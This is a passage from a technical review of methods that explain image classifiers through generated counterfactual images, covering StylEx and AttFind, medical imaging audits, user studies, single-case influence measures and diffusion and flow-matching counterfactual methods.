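Because AttFind sets aside the images that a chosen attribute already covers, it picks a varied set of attributes, which may not be the ones with the largest average effects. Suppose that, in 100 pictures of dogs, pointed ears add 3 to the "cat" score in 60 pictures, narrow pupils add 2.5 in the same 60, and a closed mouth adds 2 in the other 40. The averages are 1.8, 1.5 and 0.8, so a ranking by average would put pupils second. AttFind picks the ears, sets aside those 60 pictures and then picks the mouth, which covers the remaining 40. A user who asks for two attributes would not learn that the classifier also responds to pupils.

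The same coordinates can explain a single image. One way is to change each one in turn on that image and show the few with the largest effect. For one face that the classifier labelled "old", this gave five attributes that differed from the top attributes for the whole dataset. The other way is to add changes one at a time, always choosing the most effective, until the decision flips. For one diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together flipped the label to "healthy".

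### Average change compared with information flow

*Explaining in Style* describes the AttFind average as an estimate of the average causal effect, one of the measures that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues rejected. This measure has the practical advantage of showing the direction of an effect, so a user learns that larger pupils lower the "cat" score, whereas information flow only shows that pupils matter. AttFind also has the advantage of starting from real images and leaving their other coordinates unchanged, so unlike the 2020 method, it doesn't need the factors to be independent.

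AttFind misses more than an ordinary average does, because it discards any coordinate that raises the score in both directions. One example is the earlier classifier that answers "8" for medium strokes and rarely for thin or thick ones. AttFind would start from the thin and thick digits. A step towards thicker strokes raises the score of the thin digits, and a step towards thinner strokes raises the score of the thick ones. Both averages are positive, so AttFind would discard stroke width, even though stroke width has an information flow of 0.33 nats. It would also discard both colours in the exclusive-or of two squares. The rule is meant to remove artefacts, since a score that rises whichever way a coordinate moves can be a sign that the images no longer look like the training data, but it also removes real effects.

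Searching thousands of coordinates also avoids choosing $K$ in advance. The axes are less arbitrary than in the 2020 method because each coordinate scales one pattern inside the network, and the network processes those patterns separately, so a rotation would generally change the images. But no theorem guarantees that a coordinate corresponds to one property, and several coordinates may control the same property.

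### How often ten coordinates flip the decision

The tests covered seven classifiers, each with at least 95% accuracy. The classifiers sorted cats from dogs, species of wild cat, faces by perceived gender and by perceived age, healthy from sick leaves, retinas with and without diabetic macular oedema (a swelling at the centre of the retina), and 200 species of bird. For six of the classifiers, the team changed up to ten of the top coordinates in 1,000 random images and counted how often the label flipped.

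| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cats | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The first two columns compare choosing coordinates by observation with choosing them by intervention, both using an ordinary GAN. Wu and colleagues' method relies on association, picking the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels, while AttFind changes the coordinates and picks those that affect the classifier's output. AttFind did far better on faces and leaves.

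The difference between the last two columns shows how much training with the classifier helps. It made almost no difference for faces, so searching an ordinary GAN would have been enough. It was essential for retinas, because the ordinary GAN generated only healthy-looking eyes. Dogs and cats differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped only a quarter of the labels, and it took 40 to flip 94%.

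When an altered image flips the classifier's label, the visible change may not be the reason. The generator can reduce the penalty on the classifier's output by adding any pattern that produces the right output, including one too faint for people to see. If changing a coordinate adds both glasses and such a pattern, the flip rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

The same paper includes two tests with people. In the first, participants saw two animations of one coordinate changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 65% to 91% for Wu and colleagues' coordinates. In the second, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier, and for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every description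 had a word in common. This was true of fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' coordinates. These are good results for consistency, but participants in both tests were never asked what the classifier would do with a new image.

### Eyes and chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test, because the relevant differences may be unfamiliar even to doctors. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight classifiers in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; final version in *eBioMedicine*, 2024). Three classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye to predict cataract, poor blood-sugar control and low haemoglobin. Three used photographs of the retina to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure. The last two used chest X-rays to predict abnormality and the patient's self-reported race.

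The team planned to explain only classifiers that had learned their task well, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Four of the eight classifiers scored lower, including those for smoking and blood sugar, at about 0.70. An explanation can still describe what a weak classifier responds to, but it is weaker evidence about the disease.

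Each generator took eight days to train on four of Google's TPU chips. It had 5,952 style coordinates, and the team dropped the 2,048 in the first two layers because they tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes. Moving the other 3,904 up and down in 1,000 images requires generating and classifying about 7.8 million images for one classifier. The team kept a coordinate if it changed the predicted probability by more than 0.15 in a large enough share of the images, and adjusted the required share until about ten coordinates per classifier remained.

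Each step was four standard deviations. If a coordinate followed a Gaussian distribution, fewer than one image in 30,000 would lie that far above the average. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large steps can produce unrealistic images.

A specialist in each field then chose the clearest and most plausible attributes, and a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers discussed them. Because of this selection, the examples below don't show how often StylEx finds something meaningful.

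The clinicians recognised many of the changes. The classifiers were more likely to predict cataract when the lens had spokes, an abnormal X-ray when the left ventricle was enlarged, smoking when the retinal veins were wider, high blood pressure when the arterioles were narrower, and low haemoglobin when the vessels on the white of the eye were fainter. The medical literature had already reported all of these associations. Paler eyelid margins made a prediction of poor blood-sugar control more likely. The panel considered this a possible new finding, perhaps connected to a gland disorder that is more common in people with diabetes.

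Other changes probably reflected how the data came about. Thicker eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, and the same attribute raised the classifier's prediction that the person was female. Women wear eyeliner more often than men and have lower haemoglobin on average. As far as the generated images show, eyeliner does affect this classifier, but because of the confounding, a user can't conclude that it has anything to do with anaemia. Lang and colleagues state that they did not design the method to establish causes, and a user reading that statement would need to distinguish what affects the classifier from what causes the condition.

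The panel could sometimes give a plausible explanation whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction. A pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, as does poor blood-sugar control, so the medical experts first expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction, but a thicker ring lowered it. The panel then suggested that the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier. Plots of the data supported this.

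Something similar happened with race, where a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbones look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside, from front to back, and the panel expected more of these among Black patients because of their higher hospitalisation rates. In this dataset, however, bedside views made up 68.9% of the images of Black patients and 75.9% of those of white patients. A summary by Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), with the same title as the paper, describes this result as consistent with the attribute. The check is useful, but it came after the first explanation had failed, and the panel did not treat the matter as settled.

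### Do such images help people?

An explanation can look convincing to its developers but teach users nothing. Making it realistic doesn't ensure that users will understand it either. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) aimed to generate retinal images that are realistic and clinically meaningful. A doctor could find such an image believable and still not know which of its changes affected the classifier's output.

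Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested users directly. They created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, built from eight blocks. One pair of legs is moved inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. They could also change the animal's colour, block shape, posture and background. In the training images, colour and block shape were correlated with the species, while posture and background were not.

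Because they controlled the drawing program, they could change one attribute at a time and measure how the trained classifier responded.

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | Share of change explained by a straight line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
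| Posture (turning) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The study counts legs, colour and shape as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. This matches the last column, but posture changes the score slightly more than shape does. Posture's effect has no consistent direction, so a linear fit doesn't capture it. A participant who called posture relevant would therefore be marked wrong, even though posture is relevant under a measure that counts any dependence, such as information flow.

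The 240 participants, all with a university degree, watched training videos and then saw one of three explanations:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, arranged in five columns by the classifier's score, with no further explanation.
- The counterfactuals were rows of images in which one animal gradually changed from one species to the other. They came from an invertible network, which can convert its internal features back into an image exactly.
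- The concepts were groups of images with highlighted regions, based on patterns that an algorithm found inside the network.

Participants then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding and analysed the remaining 192 responses.

| Correct answers | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
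|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the baseline was not statistically significant. Exclusions may also have favoured the counterfactuals, since 18 of the 80 people in that group were removed, against 9 of 80 in the baseline group. Participants shown concepts did worse than guessing. The highlights usually covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell whether they referred to its legs, colour or shape, a long-standing problem with saliency maps.

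Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which many in the baseline group missed. Some participants reasoned that colour could not matter because both species came in both colours. A row of images avoids this mistake by showing the same animal changing colour as its score changes.

Counterfactuals misled some people about the background, which was irrelevant. It changed by only 0.045 along each row, on a scale from 0 to 1, while leg position changed by 0.66. Of the 21 people who mentioned a change in the background, 12 concluded that it was relevant. A generator that alters something irrelevant can therefore mislead careful viewers more than inattentive ones. Factor sweeps have the same problem, because a slight thickening of a digit could look like part of the explanation.

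These results do not transfer directly to StylEx or the 2020 method. Each row changed every relevant attribute at once, whereas a sweep or a StylEx animation changes one factor, which might make the background easier to rule out. The questionnaire also named the five attributes in advance. A doctor looking at retinas would have to notice the relevant attribute first, and a sorted grid of photographs may be much less helpful for that. But the grid takes almost no work to make, and developers who claim that their generated images help people should have to show that the images help more than the grid does.

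### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand the factors themselves, without any classifier. A participant sees a target image and a second image with a slider for each factor, and moves the sliders until the two images match closely enough. Someone who knows what each slider does should be able to do this quickly.

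The first tests used simple shapes and curves whose true factors were known. For the shapes, participants completed 75% of the tasks when the sliders controlled the true factors, 51% when they controlled factors from a VAE, and 15% when they controlled factors from a plain autoencoder, which has no penalty to organise its codes. For the curves, the figures were 83%, 63% and 34%.

On MNIST digits, with five factors, the ordinary VAE scored 40%, hardly better than the autoencoder's 38%. A variant that penalises dependence between factors reached 62%. The best model, at 73%, also used digit labels in training so that one control selected the digit and the others changed its style. Only 15 people tested each model, and the team dropped those who completed none of the seven tasks, which probably makes the harder models look easier to use than they were. Still, the VAE result suggests that people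 may struggle to interpret the noncausal factors in the 2020 method, which are trained in much the same way as an ordinary VAE's.

Ross and colleagues also used a more common kind of test, in which participants looked at example images and judged whether one factor was low, medium or high. For the curves, people scored 81% with the autoencoder but only 65% with the true factors. Interviews suggested that this was because participants matched pictures by appearance without working out what a factor meant. One described the approach as "blind trust". The animation-matching test for StylEx allows the same shortcut, so its scores above 90% show that the changes look consistent, but not that people understand them.

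### Giving the factors names

One objection to the 2020 method was that $\alpha$ has no name, to which one can reply that people can name it by looking at a sweep. The slider study gives some of the best evidence on whether people choose similar names, because five participants independently labelled the factors of each five-factor digit model.

| Model and factor | Names that participants gave |
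|---|---|
| Autoencoder, factor 2 | "thickness" (one person) |
| VAE variant without labels, factor 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |
| Model with digit labels, digit control | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Model with digit labels, style factor 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| Model with digit labels, style factor 1 | "up", "Widthish", "paint white", "rotate cw, change focus" |

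Participants agreed on the digit control, which the model had learned from human labels, and mostly on rotation ("ccw" means counterclockwise). They did not agree at all on the last factor, although it came from the most understandable model. Some could use a slider but couldn't name what it changed. One compared the task to a game in which "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

StylEx produced more agreement than this, but on images of faces, cats and dogs, which everyone has the words to describe. On medical images, Lang and colleagues found some changes that the experts could see but not describe. Even an attribute that has a name can be reported inconsistently. The 2023 version of their paper says in its results that overexposed, darker X-rays raised the prediction of abnormality, but its abstract and discussion attribute the effect to underexposure. Anyone correcting the dataset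 would need to know which is right.

A language model that accepts images could also write names for thousands of coordinates. Its answers would need the same scrutiny. Getting the same name from one model ten times is weaker evidence than ten people agreeing, because the same biases can affect all ten of the model's answers. The model might also give the textbook sign for the classifier's task when the sweep shows something else.

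Agreement on a name doesn't show that the name describes what the classifier responds to. Ten people could all say "glasses" because glasses are the most noticeable change, while the coordinate also wrinkles the skin and the classifier responds to the wrinkles. A better test is to use the name to predict how the classifier's output will change on real photographs. For the eyeliner attribute, researchers could photograph the same people with and without eyeliner and compare the outputs. If the output changes as much as it did in the generated images, "eyeliner" is a good name for what the classifier responds to. If it hardly changes, the coordinate must be altering something else as well.

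When nobody can make the change by hand, as with an enlarged heart, annotators could label existing images for the named property. Researchers could then estimate its effect as they would for any labelled concept, but they would again have to account for other features that tend to accompany an enlarged heart.

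## Explaining the whole classifier or one image

A factor name such as "glasses" describes what a classifier responds to across many faces, but it may not explain why the classifier labelled one person's photograph "old". The 2020 method can explain both the classifier and a single decision with one trained model. The user explains the classifier by sweeping each causal factor from many starting images and looking for a common pattern. For a single decision, the user encodes that image and sweeps each factor starting from its code.

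Suppose a particular 3 has the code $\alpha=-0.8$, and the label changes to "8" when the sweep reaches 0.1. The images in between show which gap closes and by how much, while the digit keeps its slant and thickness. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add that the latent values are informative on their own, since a 3 at −0.8 is further from the label change than one at −0.2. Neither the sweep nor the comparison of latent values requires more training.

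Each row of the published grid for 3s and 8s is a local explanation, and the reader generalises from the rows. That is reasonable for those digits because the rows look alike. But each sweep starts from the VAE's reconstruction, so it explains the decision on the original image only if the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label. The label is most likely to change for images with unusual details or uncertain labels, which are often the ones people ask about.

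### What the average hides

Suppose a version of the sharp "and" classifier outputs "8" when both loops of a digit are closed and "3" otherwise. Factor $\alpha_1$ controls the upper loop and $\alpha_2$ controls the lower. A loop is closed when its factor is positive. The factors are independent and symmetric around zero, so each loop is closed in half the digits.

A quarter of the digits get the label "8", so the entropy of the label is 0.562 nats. If the upper loop is open, the label is certain. If it is closed, the label depends on the lower loop and is equally likely to be "3" or "8". The influence of the upper loop is therefore

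$$I(\alpha_1;Y)=0.562-\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.216\ \text{nats}$$

The lower loop has the same influence, so a bar chart would show two equal bars. The table shows what happens to individual digits.

| Upper loop | Lower loop | Share of digits | Label | Changing only the upper loop | Changing only the lower loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | 25% | 8 | label changes | label changes |
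| closed | open | 25% | 3 | no effect | label changes |
| open | closed | 25% | 3 | label changes | no effect |
| open | open | 25% | 3 | no effect | no effect |

For half of all digits, sweeping $\alpha_1$ doesn't change the label. The upper loop's influence is ln 2 nats when we hold the lower loop closed, because the upper loop then decides the label, and zero when we hold the lower loop open. The conditional influence is the average of the two, 0.347 nats, which isn't the influence for any single digit.

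Sweeping the factors one at a time is most misleading for digits with both loops open. A user who encodes one of these digits and does this would conclude that neither loop matters, even though closing both would change the label.

This problem is separate from the trade-off between influence and data fidelity that $\lambda$ controls. Even if the decoder reproduced the data perfectly and gave each loop its own factor, the average would hide the same differences between digits.

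### Measuring influence in a single case

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) use a lottery to illustrate the gap between an average and a single case. Winning greatly changes a person's spending, so the average causal effect is large. But mutual information also depends on how often people win, and almost nobody does, so the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero.

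The same thing can happen to a classifier with a rare flaw. Suppose one image in a thousand has a grey dot in the corner, and the classifier labels every image with the dot "8", along with half of the other images. The dot determines the label wherever it appears, but the information flow from the dot to the label is only about 0.0007 nats, so the 2020 objective gives almost no reward for learning a factor that controls the dot.

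Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, proposed a measure for single cases in time series, such as the effect of one stock index on another on a given day. It takes the forecast based on the whole past, compares it with a forecast that leaves out the suspected cause, and reports the KL divergence between them. For a latent factor set to the value $u$, the same idea gives

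$$\kappa(u)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(y\,|\,do(u))\;\Big\|\;\sum_{u'}p(u')\,p(y\,|\,do(u'))\Big)$$

This is the inner sum in the definition of information flow, before the outer sum averages it over $u$. In the loop example, an open upper loop scores 0.288 nats because it determines the label, and a closed one scores 0.144. Their average is the 0.216 nats from before.

Schamberg and Coleman chose the KL divergence because the alternative, measuring how much the entropy of the label falls when we learn $u$, can mislead for single values of $u$. The two measures have the same average. But closing the upper loop raises the entropy from 0.562 to 0.693 nats, so the entropy measure would give it an influence of −0.131 nats. It would also give zero to a factor value that moved the probability of "8" from 90% to 10%, because the two distributions are equally uncertain. The KL divergence is never negative,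 and for that move it is 1.76 nats.

They use the example of a gambler with inside information about horse races to show why a single-case measure is useful. If the information is worth less on average than the racetrack's margin, a gambler who knows only the average should not bet. A gambler who computes the measure before each race can bet on the few races in which the information is worth more than the margin.

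A developer could use such scores in the same way, by listing the images on which a factor has unusual influence. To score a factor for one image, we fix all the other factors at that image's values. The upper loop's score is then ln 2 for digits with a closed lower loop and zero for the rest. The same calculation for $\beta$ would find any garments whose label depends on a noncausal factor. The developer still wouldn't find the digits that need two changes at once without also scoring the factors in pairs.

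A score doesn't show what would have to change in the image. Schamberg and Coleman avoid asking whether a particular cause produced a particular outcome, because nobody can observe the same history with and without the cause. This isn't a problem for a classifier, because anyone can alter the image and run the classifier again.

### Searching for the nearest image with another label

Many methods skip the shared factors altogether and run a separate search for each image. They look for a counterfactual image, which in the simplest definition is the closest image $x'$ that the classifier $f$ labels differently from the original $x$:

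$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Taken literally, this definition usually leads to a change too small to see. Suppose the difference between two labels' scores is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If we shift each value by one of its 255 brightness levels, in whichever direction increases the difference, the difference grows by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. That is enough to raise a label's probability from 5% to 95%. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. They show that the classifier is fragile, but a user can't learn from them which property of the object mattered.

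The usual remedy is to require $x'$ to also be a plausible member of its new class. In practice, methods search over the codes of a generative model instead of over pixels. The 2020 paper suggests that its own factors could be used for this search, because it would involve only a few numbers and every code would decode to a realistic image.

However, a generative model is not enough by itself to produce meaningful changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that a gradient search over the codes of an autoencoder produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. This is probably because codes for large images contain thousands of numbers, so the decoder can draw a faint pattern anywhere. The changes became more meaningful when the search also used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images.

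Diffusion methods differ in how they combine the classifier with the removal of noise:

- DiME adds noise to the image, removes it, and uses the classifier's gradient on the clean result to adjust the noisy version. It repeats this until the label changes.
- ACE begins with an adversarial change and lets the diffusion model turn it into something realistic.
- DVCE brings in a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial changes, and follows its gradient as long as it stays within a certain angle of the first classifier's gradient.
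- *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* filters the classifier's gradient, keeping the parts that agree with what the diffusion model has learned about the classes.

All these guards can hide a real flaw in the classifier from the user. If the classifier relies on a faint texture, a method that suppresses faint textures will show some other change instead. With DVCE and the gradient filter, part of the explanation also comes from what a second model has learned about the class.

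### Three methods based on flow matching

Three recent methods use flow matching, which trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. In training, we draw a starting point $z_0$ and an end point $z_1$, pick a random point on the straight line between them, and train the network to predict the direction $z_1-z_0$ at that point. To use the network, we start at a new point and follow the predicted directions in small steps.

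*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow, a network that transports Gaussian noise to the codes of a VAE, and gives it the label that the classifier assigns to each training image. To make a counterfactual, the method follows the flow backwards under the current label ("lifting"), which removes the class information, and then forwards under the new label ("landing").

Suppose the code is a single number, with the 3s spread around −2 and the 8s around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A 3 at −1.5 is half a unit above the average 3. Lifting takes it to 0.5, and landing then takes it to 2.5, half a unit above the average 8. The digit changes class but keeps its position relative to the class average, which represents its style.

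The method needs only labels from the classifier, not gradients, and Cao and colleagues also use human annotators in place of a classifier. However, the flow is trained on one classifier's labels, so a new classifier requires a new flow.

Their aim also differs slightly from explaining a mistake. Suppose the true boundary between 3s and 8s is at 0, but the classifier puts it at −1. The nearest counterfactual to our 3 is then just past −1 and still looks like a 3, which shows an auditor what is wrong. LeapFactual is designed to continue past the learned boundary to a convincing 8. The paper calls such images reliable and uses them as new training data. They are more useful for learning what an 8 looks like than for finding out which images this classifier labels as 8s.

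The difference between observing and intervening also matters again when the flow depends on the class. In the earlier handwriting example, thick strokes were more common among the digits labelled "8". With an exact flow, one complete lift and landing would turn a set of 3s that is 26% thick into a set of 8s that is 74% thick. At least 48% of the digits would therefore gain thicker strokes, even though the classifier ignored thickness.

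*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) transports the image directly to its counterfactual, without going through noise. During training, it pairs each image with the most similar image in a small batch that the classifier puts in the target class. A VAE measures the similarity, but the flow works on pixels. A thin 3 will tend to be paired with a thin 8, which should reduce the problem with thickness. The published digits do keep their thickness and slant.

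A second training term rewards images that the classifier assigns to the target class, with more weight towards the end of the path. This term requires the classifier's gradients and could also reward a faint adversarial pattern. The first term is the main guard against this, since it pulls each result towards a real image. Once the network is trained, generating a counterfactual requires only the classifier's current label and one pass along the flow.

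**CLEAR.** Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use public, already trained models and search afresh for each image:

1. Encode the photograph and mix its code with noise, in the proportion 60% to 40%.
2. Take 20 steps along the flow towards a clean image. At each step, run the classifier on an estimate of the final image and compute the gradient towards the new label.
3. If that gradient partly opposes the flow, weaken the opposing part and keep the rest. Limit its size so that it cannot overwhelm the flow.
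4. Allow changes only in a region that Grad-CAM, a saliency method, marks as important for the new label.
5. At the end, copy the original pixels back everywhere outside that region.

This requires more access to the classifier than the other two methods, because it needs gradients for every image, and Grad-CAM also uses the network's internal activations.

The table gives results for two classifiers of celebrity faces. The flip rate is the share of images whose label changed. FID measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. Face similarity measures how closely each generated face matches the original, so higher is better. MaskDiME is a faster variant of DiME that changes only part of the image.

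| Method | Flip rate, smile / age | FID, smile / age | Face similarity, smile / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% / 97.0% | 18.1 / 18.7 | 0.67 / 0.66 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% / 99.6% | 2.51 / 4.43 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* | not given | 13.6 / 14.2 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% / 100.0% | 2.18 / 4.11 | 0.94 / 0.91 |

CLEAR was also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. Two other methods in the comparison did better than CLEAR on face similarity for age, both scoring 0.96.

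None of these scores measures whether the change explains the decision. Adversarial examples would also have a flip rate close to 100%, and they would be closer to the original than any of these images. Copying most of the pixels from a real photograph also improves realism and similarity, even if the edited patch looks odd. To choose the region, the method starts from the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 12% for age and keeps only the largest connected part, so it could not show that a classifier relied on both the mouth and the background.

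Cao and colleagues describe LeapFactual's images as accurate and realistic on several benchmarks. Sevellec and colleagues report that CounterFlow matches or beats earlier methods at producing realistic images and flipping the label, with a fraction of the computation. Their examples are handwritten digits and the 32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, so these claims can't be compared directly with CLEAR's results on 256-pixel faces.

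An earlier galaxy classifier shows that a high closeness score can mean little. Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2024), in *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, built a network that generates its own counterfactuals. Its images scored 0.96 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. For galaxies with different kinds of spiral arms, the counterfactual looked almost the same as the original. The paper attributes this to compression, which removed the fine structure of the arms before the network classified the image, so the decoder could not draw it.

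### Could a causal factor be invisible?

A similar risk arises when training the 2020 method. To increase the causal influence term $\mathcal C$, the training algorithm backpropagates the classifier's gradient through the image to update the decoder's weights, much as an adversarial search uses that gradient to change the pixels. The decoder could learn to add a faint pattern when $\alpha$ is positive and subtract it when $\alpha$ is negative.

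The data fidelity term $\mathcal D$ penalises such a pattern, but perhaps not enough. Suppose $\mathcal D$ measures reconstruction by squared error with unit variance, and the pattern shifts each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is then 784 × 0.05² / 2 ≈ 0.98. Weighted by $\lambda=0.05$, it lowers the objective by only about 0.05, whereas $\mathcal C$ could rise by up to 0.69 nats if the classifier responded to the pattern.

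It is less clear whether training would find such a pattern. A search for one image can tailor the pattern to that image, but the decoder needs a pattern, or a family of related ones, that works across all images. In the published sweeps the loops visibly close, so the factor controls something meaningful. It could still add a faint pattern as well, and the same is possible in StylEx.

Real images can test whether the decoder's pattern is responsible for the influence of $\alpha$. The decoder hasn't added its pattern to them, so if the pattern is responsible, their codes should predict the classifier's labels poorly. Replacing factors and decoding the result, as in the clothing experiment, wouldn't detect the problem because the decoder would add the pattern again.

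Having few factors helps once training is over. A search for a counterfactual over eight factors can only combine changes that the decoder has already learned, whereas a search over thousands of numbers can produce new patterns. The 2020 paper's claim that every code gives a realistic image is too strong, since codes far from the centre of the prior may not.

### Counterfactuals without a generative model

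In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using generative models at all, because the generator and the classifier are both black boxes and a doctor can't tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator's biases. Their method instead uses images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased.

The first stage finds the pixels responsible for each of those labels. A set of pixels is sufficient if the image keeps its label when a fixed value, typically black, replaces all the other pixels, and if no smaller part of the set would keep the label. A complete set must also be necessary, meaning that blacking it out in the full image changes the label. The tool ReX approximates these sets by dividing the image into four parts, testing every combination of masked parts, and subdividing the combinations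 that keep the label. It repeats this from many random divisions and ranks the pixels by how often they contribute.

The second stage starts from an image that the classifier labels healthy:

1. Find the most similar diseased image and list the brightness values in its sufficient or complete set.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, either at the corresponding location or where a doctor chooses.
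3. Move the pixels in the rectangle one step towards the nearest values on the list and run the classifier.
4. Take larger steps, and then try larger rectangles, until the label changes or the image differs too much from the original.
5. Smooth the edges of the altered patch.

The method needs only labels from the classifier and always gives the same answer for the same image. Kelly and colleagues applied it to 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They report that it changed the predictions and that its altered images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods.

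Closeness is again weak evidence, because this method allows changes that no disease would produce. The list contains brightness values without their arrangement, so the altered patch may have the brightness of a tumour without its shape. The paper treats this as acceptable because its purpose is to audit the classifier, and an auditor wants to find labels that change for a meaningless patch. A realistic image would probably be more helpful to a doctor who wants to know what the classifier would count as a tumour in this patient.

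ReX blacks out parts of the image, which exposes it to missingness bias, so the sufficient and complete sets may partly reflect the classifier's response to black regions. A smaller problem is that the printed algorithm smooths the patch after the label has changed and returns the image without running the classifier again, so the smoothing could undo the label change.

### From single images back to the classifier

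A user with a thousand counterfactual images still has to find out what they have in common. The simplest approach is to describe each change in words and count the descriptions. For the classifier that requires two closed loops, a perfect search would close the upper loop in two thirds of the 3s and the lower loop in two thirds. These counts don't show that a third of the 3s needed both changes.

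Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, look for one change that works for every image. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which pairs a diffusion model with a code describing the image's content. They find directions in the space of codes that flip the classifier's decisions across a whole dataset, using a single image and no gradients from the classifier. Further directions add variety to the explanations.

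Surprisingly, one image is enough, which makes a global explanation much easier to compute. But a direction that flips every image may change more than any single image requires. In the loop example, increasing both factors turns every 3 into an 8, including the digits that needed only one loop closed. Step size also matters, because a long enough step towards a typical 8 would flip almost any digit. A single causal factor from the 2020 method could have the same weakness, since with two labels the method can combine both loops into one factor.

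*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) keeps several shared axes and uses them to build counterfactuals for single images. In one version, it first trains a linear model to imitate the classifier. If $z$ is the code of an image, $w$ holds the linear model's weights and $v_k$ is one of the axes, the new code is

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^Tz}{w^Tv_k}\,v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^T$ gives $w^Tz'=-w^Tz$, so a single calculation changes the sign of the linear score. If an axis has little effect on the decision, $w^Tv_k$ is close to zero and the step becomes very large, which probably takes the code far from the codes of real images.

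The more serious problem is that the calculation explains the linear model rather than the classifier. Suppose a digit has both loops open, with code $(-1,-1)$, and the linear model gives both factors a weight of 1. Changing only the upper loop's factor to 3 gives the code $(3,-1)$ and raises the linear score from −2 to 2. But the lower loop is still open, so the classifier still labels the image "3". Running the classifier on the decoded image would reveal the error but wouldn't correct the explanation.

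Another approach uses labels. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use flow matching to change one recorded attribute of a particular X-ray, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the view. This step doesn't use the classifier. A user can then run the classifier on both versions to measure the effect for one patient, and average the effects over many patients, as in the causal concept effect. The researchers report that their images can reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut. The individual and average effects both refer to the same named attributes, but the method covers only attributes that someone recorded.

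### Choosing between shared factors and separate searches

The two designs use their computation at different times. One explanation from the 2020 method required about 20 million generated images during training, after which a sweep needs only a few. CLEAR runs the classifier about 20 times per image and needs no training for a new classifier, so it would reach 20 million runs after a million images, not counting the computation used to train its public generative model. For a few disputed decisions, the separate search therefore takes much less computation. CounterFlow and LeapFactual fall in between, since they train once per classifier and then produce each image fairly quickly.

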